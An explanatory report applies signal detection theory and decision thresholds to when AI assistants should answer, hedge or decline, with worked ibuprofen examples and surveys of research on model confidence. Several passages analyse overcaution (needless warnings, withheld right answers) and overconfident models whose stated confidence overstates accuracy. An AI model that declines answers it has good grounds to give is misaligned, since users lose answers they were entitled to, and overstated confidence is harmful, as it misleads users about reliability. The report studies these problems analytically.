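# When an AI assistant should answer, hedge or decline: setting the thresholds

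## The choice between answering, hedging and declining

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. Their answers are sometimes wrong. An assistant can answer plainly, hedge by stating its doubt along with the answer, or decline to answer because it may be wrong. A threshold sets how sure the assistant should be before it chooses one of these options over another. People who issue tornado warnings or read medical scans have had to set similar thresholds for decades.

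Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant whether they can take ibuprofen on top of another painkiller, and the assistant's best guess is yes. If the other painkiller is paracetamol, the guess is right. *Cautions with other medicines*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), lists the pair as safe. But the guess is wrong for naproxen, which belongs to the same group of drugs as ibuprofen. The NHS tells people not to combine the two without talking to a pharmacist or doctor. The assistant can answer yes, hedge or decline, and each choice has different drawbacks.

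| Reply | If "yes" is right (paracetamol) | If "yes" is wrong (naproxen) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer: "Yes, you can." | No cost: the person takes the tablet | The person combines the drugs and has no reason to check |
| Hedge: "Probably yes, but I'm not certain. Check with a pharmacist." | An unnecessary check, or pain while they wait | A wrong answer, with a reason to check it |
| Decline: "I can't answer that reliably. Ask a pharmacist." | The person loses a correct answer | No harm from the assistant, but no answer either |

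A hedge expresses doubt about the assistant's own answer, and an answer can sound cautious without doing that. For example, "No, never combine them", about ibuprofen and paracetamol, is a wrong answer with no hedge. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only serious interactions. It produced 726 alerts, 349 of them for combinations with no interaction listed in a standard reference tool. The alerts were the model's answers, so wherever the reference tool is right (and it is not infallible), these 349 were false alarms given without any expression of doubt. From here on, "warning" means a warning that the assistant's own answer may be wrong.

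### Declining is not a safety refusal

An assistant declines when it withholds an answer because the answer might be wrong. In a safety refusal, the assistant may know the answer, such as how to make a nerve agent, but withholds it because it judges the request harmful. The two are easy to confuse because both can produce the same reply ("I can't help with that"). They depend on different abilities, so recognising dangerous requests is no evidence that an assistant can recognise its own mistakes.

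In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied safety refusals in 13 models by varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The instructions mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse, and had much less effect on how well it distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Whether the same holds for declining would have to be tested separately.

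Published work does not always separate declining out of uncertainty from refusing for safety. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. It counted an agent as abstaining when it held back because the result would be incorrect, harmful or unjustified by what it knew. The paper also notes that earlier work on question-answering counts communicating uncertainty as abstention, which includes what this report calls hedging. Two papers' abstention rates may therefore measure different behaviour. This report mainly covers declining and hedging out of uncertainty, and discusses safety refusals for contrast.

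### Evidence, a cut-off and four outcomes

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for analysing choices of this sort. It began in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). David Green and John Swets developed the work into a general theory of how people detect and distinguish sights and sounds. Their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, is still the usual reference.

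Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with a foggy street at night, where you hear something like footsteps, half see a shape and have to decide whether somebody is there. The theory treats all the clues as adding up to a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies, so an empty street will sometimes produce more evidence than an occupied one. Plotted, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for "somebody" and one for "nobody". The observer can only pick a cut-off and say "yes" above it, and any cut-off will sometimes lead to a "yes" when nobody is there and a "no" when somebody is.

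The signal an assistant has to detect is that its own answer would be wrong. The evidence is anything that tends to accompany a wrong answer, such as disagreement between several attempts at the same question. If the evidence is above the cut-off, the assistant warns the user by hedging or declining, and otherwise it answers plainly. There are four possible outcomes, because the answer could be right or wrong in either case.

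| | The answer would be wrong | The answer would be right |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant hedges or declines** | Hit | False alarm (needless warning) |
| **The assistant answers plainly** | Miss (missed warning) | Correct rejection |

"Correct rejection" is a clumsy name for the best outcome in the table, a right answer given without a warning. The hit rate is the share of would-be-wrong answers that drew a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of would-be-right answers that did. Both are harder to measure when the assistant declines, because there is no answer to mark. The evaluator has to make it answer the same question anyway to see whether it would have been right.

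### Sensitivity and criterion

An assistant can miss many of its errors for two quite different reasons. It may be unable to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, or it may tell them apart well enough and still demand a lot of evidence before it warns. Signal detection theory gives each of these its own number, and both come from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

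The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d' is zero, the assistant cannot tell its errors from its correct answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the assistant warns on slight evidence, and a positive c means it warns only on strong evidence.

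Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the peaks of the signal and noise distributions lie two standard deviations apart and the cut-off sits half a standard deviation above the lower peak. The hit rate is then 93.32% and the false alarm rate 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. An assistant with these rates would flag nearly all of its errors, but also almost a third of its correct answers.

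With d' fixed, moving the cut-off can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. A few points from two such curves show how much sensitivity matters.

| Correct answers that draw a needless warning | Errors caught if d' = 2 | Errors caught if d' = 1 |
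|---|---|---|
| 31% | 93% | 69% |
| 16% | 84% | 50% |
| 7% | 69% | 31% |
| 2% | 50% | 16% |

Moving down a column changes only the threshold, while moving from the right-hand column to the middle one requires a better detector. Every curve also includes two useless extremes. Warning about everything catches all errors but casts doubt on every correct answer, and warning about nothing catches no errors. Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more evidence of error than a randomly chosen right one. The area ranges from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation, and is about 0.76 for d' = 1 and 0.92 for d' = 2.

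The two numbers should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, so remedies aimed at failing eyesight or attention would not work. The same ambiguity arises with language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, was almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Measures of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, can also hide this difference. *LLMs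 as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that the common measures mix a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to be confident or cautious.

The formulas assume bell-shaped curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width part "particularly suspect". If the widths differ, d' changes with the cut-off and no longer measures sensitivity alone. Checking this assumption requires graded responses rather than yes-or-no ones, which is a reason to prefer test data in which the assistant states a probability.

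An assistant that can answer plainly, hedge or decline has two cut-offs, one between answering and hedging and a higher one between hedging and declining. Each gives its own point on the ROC curve. Counting hedges and declines together as "warnings" uses only the lower cut-off. Where each cut-off should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common errors are.

### Reversed signs and two kinds of false alarm rate

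Papers differ on whether they follow the convention above, in which error is the signal and warning is the response. Liu and colleagues use its equivalent for agents, where the signal is a task the agent should not carry out and a positive c means a leaning toward action. Dong and colleagues instead treat acting as the response, so a positive c means reluctance to act. The formulas are identical, but swapping the roles turns correct rejections into hits and misses into false alarms, which leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. For example, Liu and colleagues report a c of 0.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the same behaviour would score −0.47 under the other convention.

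Psychologists call a low cut-off "liberal" and a high one "conservative", whichever response is being counted. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) attributes some hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) to a criterion that is "too liberal", meaning that the model is too ready to answer. This report counts warnings instead, so the same model's criterion is too high. Some textbooks also measure c from a different starting point. Landy measures it from the peak of the no-signal curve, which would change the c of −0.5 in the worked example to +0.5, with no change in behaviour.

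The false alarm *rate* is different from the false alarm *ratio*, which is the share of warnings that no event followed. A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, illustrates the difference with an invented year of rain forecasts. Forecasters predict rain on 120 days, and 38 of them stay dry, so the ratio is 38 out of 120, or 32%. The year has 260 dry days in total, so the rate is 38 out of 260, or 15%. Weather services usually report the ratio. In *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a group of meteorologists corrected their own confusion of the two terms and found that 10 of the 26 articles they checked in American Meteorological Society journals had used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

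For assistants the difference can be large, because the ratio depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If the assistant with a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5 is given 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong, it issues about 467 justified warnings and 154 needless ones, a false alarm ratio of 25%. If it would get only 100 wrong, it issues about 93 justified warnings and 278 needless ones, and the ratio is 75%. The detector and the cut-off are the same in both cases, and so is the false alarm rate, at 31%. A more knowledgeable assistant can therefore seem more overcautious to its users, because they see the warnings but not the rates behind them.

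### How far the comparison with public warnings goes

Meteorologists count the same four outcomes, partly because they borrowed from the same source. Glahn (2004) credits Ian Mason with building on Swets's work to bring the ROC curve into the meteorological literature in the early 1980s. Decades of research on storm warnings and machine alarms are therefore relevant to assistants, though the fit is closer for hedges than for declines.

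A hedge gives the user an answer and a warning that it may be wrong, which they can ignore as residents can ignore a tornado siren. A decline also warns the user but withholds the answer, so if the answer would have been right, they lose all of it and may never find out. After a needless tornado warning, the town can see that no tornado came, but a user who gets a decline about paracetamol doesn't learn that the assistant had the right answer. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is carrying on without checking when there is no warning. A user can choose whether to comply only if they have an answer to go ahead with.

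## Deriving the cut-offs from the costs of each error

Suppose for now that an assistant cannot hedge, so it has to answer plainly or decline. Score a right answer as +1, a decline as 0 and a wrong answer as −λ. The penalty λ (lambda) is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. If the assistant's best guess about ibuprofen has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average

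p − λ(1 − p)

Declining scores 0, so answering is at least as good whenever p ≥ λ(1 − p). Collecting the p's on one side gives the rule:

answer when p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Equivalently, the assistant should answer when the odds of being right are at least λ to 1, where λ is the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold to test whether models respond to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same scores to train models. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, so a medical assistant would answer only when it was at least 99% sure.

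The idea is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual modern statement of this rule, a wrong classification has a penalty of 1, a right one has no penalty, and a rejection has a penalty somewhere in between. The system should classify only if its probability of being right exceeds one minus the rejection penalty. A rejection penalty of 0.2 therefore gives a threshold of 80%, the same as λ = 4.

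Papers use other scales too, but on all of them the threshold depends only on λ, which is how much declining saves when the answer would have been wrong, divided by how much it loses when the answer would have been right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) picks the threshold first and sets the scores to match, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. One of the prompts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. No answer loses points on that scale, but the threshold is 75%, just as it is with a penalty of 3.

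Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, show that choosing this ratio is equivalent to choosing a minimum accuracy. If avoiding a confident error matters twice as much as getting a confident right answer, the required chance of being right is two-thirds. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore also sets a penalty, even if they choose the threshold by feel. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was as likely to abstain as to answer at about 77% confidence, which corresponds to a λ of about 3.3.

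### From a probability to a cut-off on the evidence

Signal detection theory places the cut-off on the evidence of error, so the rule has to be restated in those terms. Before any evidence is considered, the odds that an answer is right are P(right)/P(wrong), calculated from the assistant's overall accuracy. If a given amount of disagreement between attempts is three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, seeing it divides those odds by three, which is the likelihood ratio.

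The assistant should answer as long as the odds after this division are still at least λ to 1. It should therefore decline once the likelihood ratio goes above

β = P(right) / (λ × P(wrong))

This is the scores above put into the standard formula for the best criterion, which Maniscalco and colleagues give for any set of rewards. If the two bell curves have equal widths, the criterion from the previous section is c = ln(β)/d'. A β of 1 puts the cut-off midway between the peaks, and a smaller β makes the assistant decline on weaker evidence.

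The threshold λ/(1+λ) depends only on the penalty λ, but β, the cut-off on the evidence, also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two assistants with λ = 4 should both answer when they are at least 80% confident, but they may need quite different values of β if their error rates differ.

### A thousand questions

Suppose an assistant would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, with a d' of 1.5 and curves of equal width. Before any evidence, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1, so β is 4/λ.

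At λ = 4, β is 1 and the cut-off lies halfway between the peaks, 0.75 standard deviations from each. About 22.7% of each curve falls on the wrong side. The assistant therefore delivers about 45 of its 200 wrong answers and withholds about 181 of its 800 right ones. The table gives the results for three penalties and for a better detector. (The totals use unrounded figures.)

| Penalty and sensitivity | Threshold | Wrong answers delivered | Right answers withheld | Error rate among delivered answers | Total utility | Utility of always answering |
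|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, d' = 1.5 | 50% | 114 | 38 | 13.0% | 649 | 600 |
| λ = 4, d' = 1.5 | 80% | 45 | 181 | 6.8% | 437 | 0 |
| λ = 9, d' = 1.5 | 90% | 20 | 334 | 4.0% | 289 | −1,000 |
| λ = 4, d' = 2.5 | 80% | 21 | 85 | 2.9% | 631 | 0 |

At a penalty of 1, the option to decline adds only 49 points to the 600 the assistant would score by answering everything. At a penalty of 9, the assistant is useful with that option and harmful without it. Totals from rows with different penalties are not comparable, because a mistake loses a different number of points in each row.

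The better detector in the last row cuts both kinds of error by more than half. An assistant with a d' of 1.5 can also get down to about 20 wrong answers, but only by withholding 334 right ones instead of 85.

The more cautious the assistant already is, the more right answers it loses for each further error it stops. Going from answering everything to the λ = 1 cut-off stops 86 wrong answers and loses 38 right ones, less than half a right answer per error stopped. Moving from there to the λ = 4 cut-off loses about two right answers per error stopped, and moving from λ = 4 to λ = 9 loses about six. This follows from the rule, because questions at the threshold have odds of λ to 1 of being right, so declining a few more of them loses λ right answers for every wrong one stopped. The best cut-off is where the number of right answers lost per error stopped equals the penalty.

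The more accurate an assistant is, the stronger the evidence it should require before it declines. Suppose that a newer version would get only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, with d' still 1.5 and the penalty still 4. β rises from 1 to 4.75, and at that threshold the assistant would deliver about 31 of its 50 wrong answers and withhold 35 right ones. It would miss 61% of its errors, compared with 23% for the older version, even though both follow the best possible policy. A low hit rate therefore doesn't show by itself that an assistant's threshold is in the wrong place.

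With a weak detector, the best policy treats almost all questions alike. If d' is 0.5 in the original example, the best policy is to decline almost none of the 1,000 questions at λ = 1 and to answer only about 74 of them at λ = 9. Changing the threshold of such an assistant mostly changes how many questions it answers and does little to improve which ones it chooses.

### Risk against coverage

Users and regulators may not agree on a penalty, but a curve of risk against coverage can describe an assistant without one. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how to draw the curve by ranking the answers by confidence, moving the threshold through all its values and plotting risk against coverage. Here are some points on the curve for the assistant that would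 get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong.

| Coverage | Risk with no ability to detect errors | Risk if d' = 1.5 | Risk if d' = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 10.2% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 20% | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.2% | 0.6% |

Every column starts at 20% because an assistant that answers everything doesn't use its detector. The risk-coverage curve contains the same information about the detector as the ROC curve, but it also includes how often the assistant is wrong. This makes it closer to what users experience, but it also means that a lower curve can come from a more knowledgeable assistant or a better detector.

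Utility at any penalty can be read off the curve. With the scores above, the average per question is

(1 + λ) × coverage × (accuracy of delivered answers − threshold)

At λ = 4 and d' = 1.5, coverage is 66.4% and the delivered answers are 93.2% accurate, 13.2 percentage points above the threshold. The formula gives 0.437 points per question, or 437 in all. An assistant whose delivered answers are less accurate than the threshold loses more points as it answers more questions.

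A single score mixes these things together. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects that a difference in score need not reflect better decisions about when to abstain, and compares systems at matched coverage instead. In the table above, comparing risks alone would favour the worse detector, because an assistant with a d' of 1.5 has a risk of 4.2% at 50% coverage, while one with a d' of 2.5 has a risk of 4.9% at 80% coverage.

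The choice of evidence can greatly change how many questions a model can answer at a given risk. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice questions, comparing a confidence score based on the average likelihood of the answer's text with one from asking the model to verify its answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the risk at 80% coverage was 36.9% with the likelihood score and 27.1% with verification. If users would tolerate a risk of 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the likelihood score and 46.3% using verification. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, verification did worse than another likelihood score, so an assistant's best source of evidence may depend on the subject.

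Mohamadi and colleagues report results on competition mathematics problems for models trained with different penalties, λ, for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong and almost never declined. With λ = 1, it got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right, about one percentage point fewer right than with no penalty. With λ = 10, it got only 2.75% wrong but declined 34% of the problems. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, there were about seven fewer right answers for each error avoided, a ratio between the two penalties, as the theory predicts. Because the models were trained separately, their answers may have changed along with their thresholds.

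Some developers may prefer to set a limit on risk and answer as many questions as it allows. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the central problem in choosing a threshold. A limit such as "no more than 5% of delivered answers may be wrong" is easier to explain to the public than a penalty, but it still implies a penalty, which changes with the detector. In the running example, a 5% limit allows 56% coverage if d' is 1.5, and at the threshold the assistant withholds about 6.6 right answers for each error it avoids. If d' is 2.5, the same limit allows 80% coverage, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The assistant with the better detector would then deliver answers that a user with a penalty of 4 would want withheld.

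### Adding the hedge

A hedge gives the assistant a middle option. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analysed a similar choice for LookOut, a 1999 scheduling aid for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut estimated the probability that a user reading an email wanted to make an appointment, and could open the calendar, ask first or do nothing. The average value of each option, plotted against that probability, is a straight line. Acting is best when the user very probably wants an appointment, doing nothing is best when they probably don't, and asking can be best in between. The thresholds are the two probabilities at which the best option changes.

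The following derivation for plain answers, hedges and declines is original, though it uses the same method. Keep the scores of +1 and −λ for plain answers and 0 for declines. Let a hedged answer be worth h if it is right and −k if it is wrong, with h between 0 and 1 and k between 0 and λ. As in the ibuprofen example, a stated doubt makes a right answer less useful and a wrong one less harmful. The three average scores are:

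- plain answer: p − λ(1 − p)
- hedge: hp − k(1 − p)
- decline: 0

Hedging beats declining when hp > k(1 − p), which gives the lower threshold:

p > k / (k + h)

A plain answer beats a hedge when what it adds if right, (1 − h)p, exceeds the extra harm it does if wrong, (λ − k)(1 − p). That gives the upper threshold:

p > (λ − k) / ((λ − k) + (1 − h))

With λ = 4, h = 0.7 and k = 1, the assistant should decline below about 59%, hedge between 59% and 91%, and answer plainly above 91%. If it could not hedge, its only threshold would be 80%. Hedging therefore replaces declining between 59% and 80%, and it replaces plain answers between 80% and 91%, even though those answers are better than declining.

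The hedging band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, and the algebra reduces to a short condition:

k < hλ

Dividing by λ gives k/λ, the fraction of a wrong answer's harm that remains when the assistant hedges. The fraction of a right answer's value that remains is h. Hedging is worthwhile only if it cuts the harm by a larger proportion than the value. In the example, it cuts the harm by 75% and the value by 30%. If k were 3, it would cut the harm by only 25%, and the assistant should not hedge at any probability.

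A hedge fails this condition if it makes readers equally less likely to act on right and wrong answers. For example, if a disclaimer makes half of all readers ignore the answer, whether it is right or wrong, and has no effect on the other half, then h is 0.5 and k is λ/2, so k equals hλ and the band disappears. A hedge has to help readers find the wrong answers, for instance by prompting them to check with a pharmacist who can tell that naproxen is the problem. The values of h and k therefore depend on what readers do with a hedge, and the 0.7 and 1 used here are only illustrations.

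With those values, the best policy divides the 1,000 questions as follows, again with d' = 1.5. (The first column adds up to 799 because of rounding.)

| Reply | Answer would be right | Answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 444 | 17 |
| Hedge | 295 | 78 |
| Decline | 60 | 105 |

Total utility rises from 437 to about 504. The assistant now gives only 17 wrong answers without a warning, down from 45, and withholds 60 right answers, down from 181. But it puts a needless warning of some kind on about 356 right answers, almost twice as many as before. If we counted false alarms and treated a hedge and a decline as equally bad, this policy would look worse than the previous one, even though its total utility is higher.

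The two thresholds are a special case of formulas from three-way decision theory, which the computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed for choices between accepting, rejecting and deferring. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies them to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a cost of 20, and asking about one has a cost of 2. For a clear instruction, asking costs 1 and refusing costs 4. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refuse when it is below 40%, and ask in between. Refusing here includes safety refusals, but the arithmetic is the same. Derner's figures are preferences rather than estimates of actual damage, and the same is probably true of any λ, h or k that a developer chooses.

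### Where the assumptions fail

The basic rule gives every decline a score of 0. If the person has nobody else to ask, or is in pain at midnight, declining should carry a penalty, s. The assistant should then answer when p is at least (λ − s)/(1 + λ), so with λ = 4 and s = 1 the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. Declining can also be worth something, especially if it sends the person to a better source. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) gives a correct abstention its own utility. If declining earns u whenever the answer would have been wrong, this is equivalent to raising the penalty for a wrong answer from λ to λ + u. So "I can't answer that reliably" and "I can't answer that reliably, but the pharmacist on your high street can" may call for different thresholds.

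**Different questions and people.** A wrong dose deserves a larger penalty than a wrong film recommendation. The mathematics allows costs to differ in this way. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case. But the costs are hard to know. Horvitz pointed out that they change even for one user, who may mind an unwanted interruption much more when concentrating on something else. LookOut therefore let people enter their own values for each outcome, or set the two thresholds directly.

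An assistant that cannot tell which questions carry a high penalty for a wrong answer has to use one threshold for all of them. That threshold should be calculated from the average penalty, which gives a different result from averaging the ideal thresholds. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate this with a commuter who chooses between a bicycle and a car, and who minds heavy rain much more than light rain. Suppose that half of the 1,000 questions have a penalty of 1 and half a penalty of 9, and that both halves are equally hard. The ideal thresholds average 70%, but the average penalty is 5, which gives a threshold of 83%. With that single threshold, the assistant scores about 397. If it knew the penalty for each question, it would score about 469. Learning what is at stake for the user therefore adds about 72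 points, roughly as much as the option to hedge added in the previous example.

**Wrong probabilities.** The rule also assumes that p is correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes exact knowledge of the probabilities as "impossible in practice", and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. If answers that the assistant rates at 80% are right only 60% of the time, then at λ = 4 each answer loses one point on average instead of breaking even.

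Wang and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers. They then replaced each model's own choices about when to answer with the λ/(1+λ) rule, applied to the model's stated confidence. Every model's score improved, but all ten still averaged below zero, the score for declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. Its score stayed negative under the right formula because it was so overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89%.

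Some errors in p are harmless. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a threshold of 80%, mistaking 88% for 96% doesn't change the decision. Developers can therefore concentrate on making confidence accurate near the thresholds they intend to use, though an assistant that serves people with different penalties needs accuracy over a wider range.

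The estimates also have to be fine-grained enough to separate the options. A common way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the votes, but Derner notes that these votes are often unanimous. All the unanimous cases then get the same probability and the same treatment. In two of the six model configurations Derner tested, a robot using only the vote never carried out a clear instruction. On an outside benchmark, this cost 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 when the system also used graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk.

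**Effects on later warnings.** So far each question has stood alone, but a user who has checked five good answers for nothing may not check the sixth. One simple correction is to charge each reply for its effect on later ones. Let a needless decline do future harm w, and a wrong plain answer future harm r on top of λ. The two-way threshold becomes

(λ + r) / (λ + r + 1 + w)

With λ = 4, setting w = 1 and r = 0 lowers the threshold from 80% to 67%, while setting w = 0 and r = 2 raises it to 86%. So whether an assistant should warn less or more than under the basic rule depends on which kind of error does more lasting damage to the way people use it. This correction still treats w and r as constants. If people react to the overall share of needless warnings, each new warning changes how much harm the next one does, and the best threshold has to be found for the whole policy at once.

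## How well current assistants detect their own errors and where they draw the line

The thresholds in the previous section depend on p, the probability that an answer is right. The assistant, or the software around it, has to estimate p from indirect evidence, and the quality of that evidence limits d'.

### Where the evidence comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token it might write next. The simplest confidence score averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this average corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The score takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial services don't provide the probabilities.

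Text that a model rates as probable can still be false. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli used small open models to score the probability of correct answers from an answer key. In most conditions, these answers scored no higher than the models' own wrong answers, so sensitivity was close to zero. When the same correct answers were compared with wrong answers picked at random, sensitivity was between 1.7 and 3.4. A model's own mistakes are the hardest errors to detect with this score because the model rated them as probable enough to write.

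Another method is the vote mentioned earlier, which measures the share of repeated attempts that agree. This works with any model but multiplies the computation needed, and it cannot detect a mistake that every attempt repeats. Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times on each of a set of tasks it should have declined. It failed 111 of them at least once, and 70 of those all three times.

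The third method is to ask the model for its confidence, usually as a whole number from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested this on six models with questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three numbers made up between 78% and 92% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. A deployer who wanted it to answer exactly half of all questions could not do so with this number alone, because no cut-off can separate answers that all score 100.

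Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale. They report a statistic called meta-d', but the formula they give for it amounts to this report's d', with a stated confidence of 90% or 95% as the cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 20, d' was 0.03 to 0.12 higher than on the usual scale for all seven models in that comparison. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 1.84 to 1.92. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered d' by 0.30 to 0.46, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top. Even a scale that ended at 97 did slightly worse than one that ended at 100. Some of these differences may depend on which side of the cut-off a frequently chosen number such as 90 or 95 falls, so a developer would need to test the exact scale the product will use.

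### What confidence scores reveal on factual questions

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong in four small open models, using 224,000 answers to factual questions. On trivia, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 (a d' of about 1) for Google's Gemma-2 to 0.85 (a d' of about 1.5) for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.

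An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That finding came largely from faulty marking. The automatic marker often rejected a correct name when it appeared inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. With corrected marks, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. This section's figures from *LLMs as Signal Detectors* still use the old marks, so they are less certain.

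Cacioli's corrected data also violate the assumption behind d' and c that scores for right and wrong answers are equally spread. The spread among wrong answers was 0.78 times the spread among right ones for Mistral-7B and 1.18 times for the base Llama. This matters when choosing a threshold, because Llama's large advantage in detecting its errors nearly disappears when the threshold is set to catch most of them. According to the fitted curves, Mistral would have to put needless warnings on 16% of its right answers to catch half of its errors, and Llama on only 5%. To catch 90% of their errors, they would have to put needless warnings on 50% and 46% of their right answers, respectively.

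Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens, is a poor substitute for a threshold because raising it can make answers worse as well as move the criterion. Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0. In this report's convention, which reverses the paper's signs, the base Llama's criterion fell from 2.51 to 1.43, so its scores became less confident. (The models had no option to decline, so this criterion describes only how high their scores ran.) The area under its curve also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86, while its accuracy on trivia fell from 59% to 34%. In the corrected data, the other three models' confidence was about equally informative at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, but their answers got worse.

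Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, came closer to changing only the criterion. Llama 3's sensitivity fell slightly, from 1.45 to 1.39, while its criterion rose from 1.92 to 2.40. The assistant version separated its errors from its correct answers about as well as the base model did, but it was more confident overall.

### Metacognitive efficiency

A model that is good at a task may also find it easier to spot its errors on that task. To compare self-assessment fairly, psychologists use meta-d'. Suppose a model labels sentences as positive or negative and rates its confidence in each label. The d' of the labelling measures how well the model separates positive sentences from negative ones. It limits how informative the confidence ratings can be, because they normally draw on the same evidence as the labels. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would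 need to produce the model's ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available evidence, and a lower ratio means that they use only some of it.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tried this with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Every ratio was above 0.5 and below 1, so all three models had evidence about their errors that their stated confidence did not reflect.

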